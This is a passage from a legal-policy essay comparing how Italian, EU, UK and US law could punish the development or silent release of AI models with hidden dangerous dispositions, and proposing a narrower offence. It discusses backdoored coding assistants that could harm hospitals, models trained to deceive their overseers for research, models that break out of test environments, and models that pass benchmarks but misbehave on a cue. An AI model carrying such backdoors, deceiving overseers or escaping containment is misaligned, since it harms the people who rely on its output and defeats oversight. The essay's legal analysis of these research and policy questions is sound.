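The AI Act treats models and systems differently. A model becomes part of a system when somebody adds other components, such as a user interface. Whether the system is high-risk depends mostly on its purpose. Rinaldini explains that one route to high-risk status is through products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. The other is a list of sensitive uses, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, recruitment, law enforcement and border control. Rinaldini's example is an ordinary manufacturer that may be using a high-risk system because it filters job applications with AI.

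A general-purpose model with a backdoor is therefore outside Article 437-bis until somebody builds it into a system with one of these uses. This is true even if the backdoor makes the model help with a biological weapon, because "high-risk" in the Act refers to a category of use, not to how much damage the model could do. An Italian court could not extend the term to cover such a model, because the constitution's principle of legality prevents judges from extending crimes by analogy.

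The coding assistant is outside the offence for the same reason. Its purpose is to write software, which is not on the list. If a hospital used its code in a medical device, the device could be high-risk, but the assistant would still be a general tool used to build it. So the first European crime aimed at unsafe AI development would probably not cover the silent release.

The rule works much better for a product with a narrow purpose. Suppose the same company builds a tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency, which the AI Act does list as high-risk. Its auditors find that the tool ranks patients with chest pain too low whenever the notes come from one brand of hospital software. The company says nothing and sells the tool to hospitals that use that brand. It has put lives in danger by leaving out an obvious safeguard, and prosecutors would not have to wait for a death. If the company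 shelved the tool, there would be no danger and no offence, even though the article also covers design and training.

Limiting the offence to high-risk systems protects most developers, including some who do not deserve it. The explanatory report's justification is that the limit concentrates criminal law on serious dangers, but requiring proof of danger already does that. The high-risk category gives developers more certainty, but it excludes the general-purpose models in which auditors are looking for hidden dispositions.

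### A list of forbidden traits

A legislature could instead name the dispositions it fears. US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. Reason magazine (2026) criticized it under the headline *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. In November, Casar described a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

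Listing the prohibited traits would make cases about hidden dispositions easier to prove, because a prosecutor would need to show only that the model had a listed trait, without estimating how often the trigger occurs or how many patients might die. Developers would also know in advance what to test for.

A narrow rule is hard to write because dangerous traits come in degrees, and useful models often have a little of them. A coding assistant that helps its maker's engineers write the training software for the next version is already helping to build better AI. The law could ban only systems that do this without human direction, but a company could then evade the ban by employing somebody to approve each step without reading it. A ban on models that break out of test environments would also need a threshold. Without one, it would treat Anthropic's Mythos 5 the same as Mythos 5.2, which broke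 out far less often.

A list can also be too short. Nobody drafting a bill on superintelligence would think to include a tendency to write poor code for hospitals, so silently releasing a model with that tendency would be lawful, even though the same law might forbid much safer products. Article 437-bis can cover such omissions because a court can apply it to a fault that nobody predicted, if the system is in a category the article covers.

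Another difficulty is deciding when such a ban starts to apply. If having a system with a forbidden trait is itself the violation, companies would again be better off not looking for the trait. Giving developers time after discovery to remove the trait or stop using the model would avoid this, though a legislature might reasonably want that time to be very short for the most dangerous traits.

### What British law did about hacking tools

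Security researchers have faced a similar problem for nearly twenty years. Attackers often find weak computers with the same programs that administrators use to protect them. Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act, in force since 2008, is meant to separate the two uses by the accused's state of mind.

It is an offence to make, adapt or supply an "article" intending that somebody use it to commit a computer crime, such as breaking into a system. It is also an offence to supply one believing that it is "likely" to be used this way, even without wanting that. An article can be a program or data, so it could presumably be a model. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

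An engineer who planted a password-activated backdoor in the coding assistant, intending to use it against hospitals, would fit the wording of this offence quite well. A charge of attempt might fail in England if the engineer had not gone beyond preparation, but section 3A applies as soon as somebody makes or adapts the article with the necessary intent. But two years is a light sentence for a plan that could kill patients, and prosecutors would still have to prove the engineer's intent.

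The silent release fits the rule's wording badly. The developer expects criminals to exploit flaws in hospital software, but they would not be using the assistant and may never have heard of it. A prosecutor would have to stretch the ordinary meaning of the words to argue that a tool for producing flawed code assists in break-ins.

Researchers have complained mainly about the word "likely", because somebody who publishes a good scanner knows that some of the people who download it will be criminals. The Crown Prosecution Service, which brings most prosecutions in England and Wales, has tried to address this through guidance. It reminds prosecutors that a legitimate industry makes such tools and that many of them have both lawful and criminal uses. It asks them to consider whether the maker developed the tool solely to commit crimes, whether people buy it through legitimate channels and use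 it widely for lawful purposes, and whether the supplier sent it to a vetted group of security professionals or posted it openly.

These questions are sensible for commercial software but less helpful for a researcher who has just released a new program for free, because it has no sales or established users. Guidance also doesn't bind the courts, and prosecutors can rewrite it. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court gave researchers firmer protection in 2009, when it interpreted a similar German offence as covering only programs developed to commit computer crimes, not dual-use tools.

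In a 2020 survey by the CyberUp Campaign and the trade association techUK, 80% of responding security professionals said they had worried about breaking the law while investigating vulnerabilities or attackers. CyberUp campaigns to reform the Computer Misuse Act, and worried professionals were probably more likely to respond. Much of the worry also concerns the Act's basic offence of unauthorised access, which has no public-interest defence, rather than section 3A. Still, the survey suggests that leaving researchers to rely on prosecutors' good sense burdens them even when few end up in court. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering a statutory defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities.

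### Models that are dangerous on purpose

Research on detecting hidden dispositions depends on models that have them. Sheshadri and colleagues could measure how often an auditing agent succeeded only because they had trained 56 models with known hidden behaviours. The sleeper-agent experiment and the work of Kumar, Petrowitsch and colleagues also involved training such models. If researchers faced prosecution for making or keeping these models, auditors would know even less about their own error rates, and courts would have less reason to trust a finding against a developer.

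Article 437-bis probably does not cover researchers who make backdoors in order to study them. The AI Act does not apply to models developed and used solely for scientific research, and a model that stays in a laboratory endangers nobody. The researchers are also reasonably safe under section 3A, because their purpose is study. Publishing is riskier, because anyone who openly posted credential-stealing agents like those of Pallakonda and colleagues, with working instructions, might have to explain to a British prosecutor why they did not think criminals were likely to use the agents.

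A ban on listed traits would threaten this kind of research more than the other two options would. A model trained to deceive its overseers, so that other people can learn to catch it, has the trait by design. Its developer could not argue that the trait was too weak to count or claim not to have known about it, so without an exemption the law would apply most clearly to people trying to reduce the danger.

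If the rule exempted anyone whose purpose is research, a commercial developer could call every unreleased model a research project. The American law on biological weapons requires registration for the most dangerous agents, which is practical for smallpox because hardly anyone can obtain it. But Kumar's model was so small that a student could repeat the experiment on modest equipment. Requiring a license would add months to work that takes days, and someone who wanted to plant a real backdoor would not apply for one.

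Conditions on conduct look more promising. Portugal changed its cybercrime law in December 2025 to protect security researchers who meet several conditions, including reporting a weakness promptly, doing no more than necessary to find it, and, soon after it is repaired, deleting any data they obtained. A legislature could not copy the Portuguese rule word for word, because it protects only people who look for weaknesses they did not create, which would exclude researchers who study backdoors by planting them.

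For models, the exemption could require researchers to keep the model out of ordinary use, to say clearly what is wrong with it if they publish it, and to make the planted behaviour no more harmful than the experiment needs. The last condition would often be easy to meet. Petrowitsch and colleagues studied a backdoor that made a model talk about whales, and *LLM Forensics* used one that switched the output to French or German. Some experiments need a dangerous behaviour, since a detector that catches talk of whales may not catch instructions for making a nerve agent. Such experiments are rare and dangerous enough that requiring approval in advance would be reasonable.

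Someone could download a backdoored research model, remove the warning label and upload it again as a useful coding tool. That person should be liable, but the researcher should not be unless he knew about the plan. This risk is still a fair argument for keeping the most harmful research models off public sites.

### What a narrower offence might look like

A legislature could punish anyone who knows that an AI model has a disposition that puts people in real danger of death or serious injury, and who releases it, or uses it where outsiders depend on its output, without taking reasonable steps to prevent that harm. This offense would be close to reckless endangerment, but it would begin at a definite moment, require knowledge, and give weight to an honest attempt to fix the model.

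Starting liability at release protects developers while they should be investigating the model, and it also protects researchers. Starting it at possession would let the state act earlier, but a developer needs to keep a faulty model to repair it, and an order can restrain the model in the meantime. A possession offence may be justified for a model with no lawful use, such as one built to design biological weapons. Because the rule mentions outsiders who depend on the output, it also covers a developer that runs the assistant only in-house but uses it to maintain hospital software.

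To prove knowledge, the prosecution should have to show that the manager understood the danger was real. If knowing that an audit had flagged the model were enough, a manager who had reasonably dismissed a false alarm could be convicted, and in the earlier example a single flag was right only about 15% of the time. The strongest evidence would be a direct measurement, like the auditors' 40%, that a second team had repeated. Somebody who blocked the second test to avoid an answer could be convicted under the rule on wilful blindness.

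A gross negligence standard would cover more of the people who deserve blame, including a company that sold its assistant to hospitals without testing it on any hospital software. But as Italy's draft shows, it would also put engineers at risk of prison under a standard that nobody has yet settled. A fine for skipping required tests would deal with that company more predictably. Criminal liability for negligence could wait until developers have something like the guidelines that Italian doctors can rely on.

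Proving danger is harder than checking for listed traits, and counting the harmful replies expected in ordinary use gives the wrong answer for some backdoors. If only one engineer knows the password, that count is close to zero because customers almost never type it, yet the engineer can produce a harmful reply whenever he likes. A statute should therefore tell courts to consider who knows the trigger or could discover it, as well as how often customers would type it by accident. Listed traits could still be used earlier, to decide which findings a developer must report, because a mistaken report does much less damage than a mistaken conviction.

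The table compares this draft with the two offences already in force.

| Case | Article 437-bis | Section 3A | Narrower offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer plants a password backdoor in the coding assistant to attack hospitals | Unlikely, as the assistant is not high-risk | Yes | Only if the engineer also controls the release |
| The developer releases the assistant silently | No | Probably not | Yes, if patients are in real danger |
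| The developer silently sells the faulty tool for ranking emergency patients | Probably, if the required measures are already in force | No | Yes |
| The developer shelves the assistant | No | No | No |
| Researchers publish a clearly labelled model with a harmless backdoor | Probably not | No | No |
| A company never tests its assistant on hospital software | No | No | No |

The draft deliberately leaves out the case in the last row, which only a duty to test can cover. It also leaves out thefts of patient records, because it covers only death and serious injury. A legislature could extend the draft to very large financial losses, but it would have to set a minimum amount, and the rule would then cover many ordinary software faults that nobody now treats as crimes.

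### Repair as a defence

Repairs to models often fail, so the rule has to specify how to treat a developer that tried to repair its model and failed. Section 5.01 of the Model Penal Code provides a defence for a person who completely abandons a crime, but a developer that repairs its model and then sells it has not abandoned anything. It needs a defence that depends on the quality of its repair effort.

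Requiring the developer to eliminate the fault would be too strict. Suppose it retrains the coding assistant and cuts the rate of flawed hospital code from 40% to 6%, still above the normal 2%. On the invented figures used earlier, the chance of at least one death or serious injury across 500 hospitals falls from about 39% to about 21%, compared with 9% for an assistant without the fault. The developer has removed more than half of the extra risk but knows that some remains. Whether it acted reasonably should depend on what else it could have done while it kept working on the fault, such as warning hospitals or blocking their requests.

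A court should give little credit for a repair that the developer tested only on standard benchmarks. Dubiński and colleagues showed that a model can pass such tests and still misbehave when given a certain cue. The developer should have to point to evidence that it retested the model on the prompts that had exposed the fault, and on new prompts not used in the retraining. Prosecutors would then have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the repair was not a serious attempt. This division of the burden is generous to developers, but it also gives them a good reason to keep the test results a regulator would want to see.
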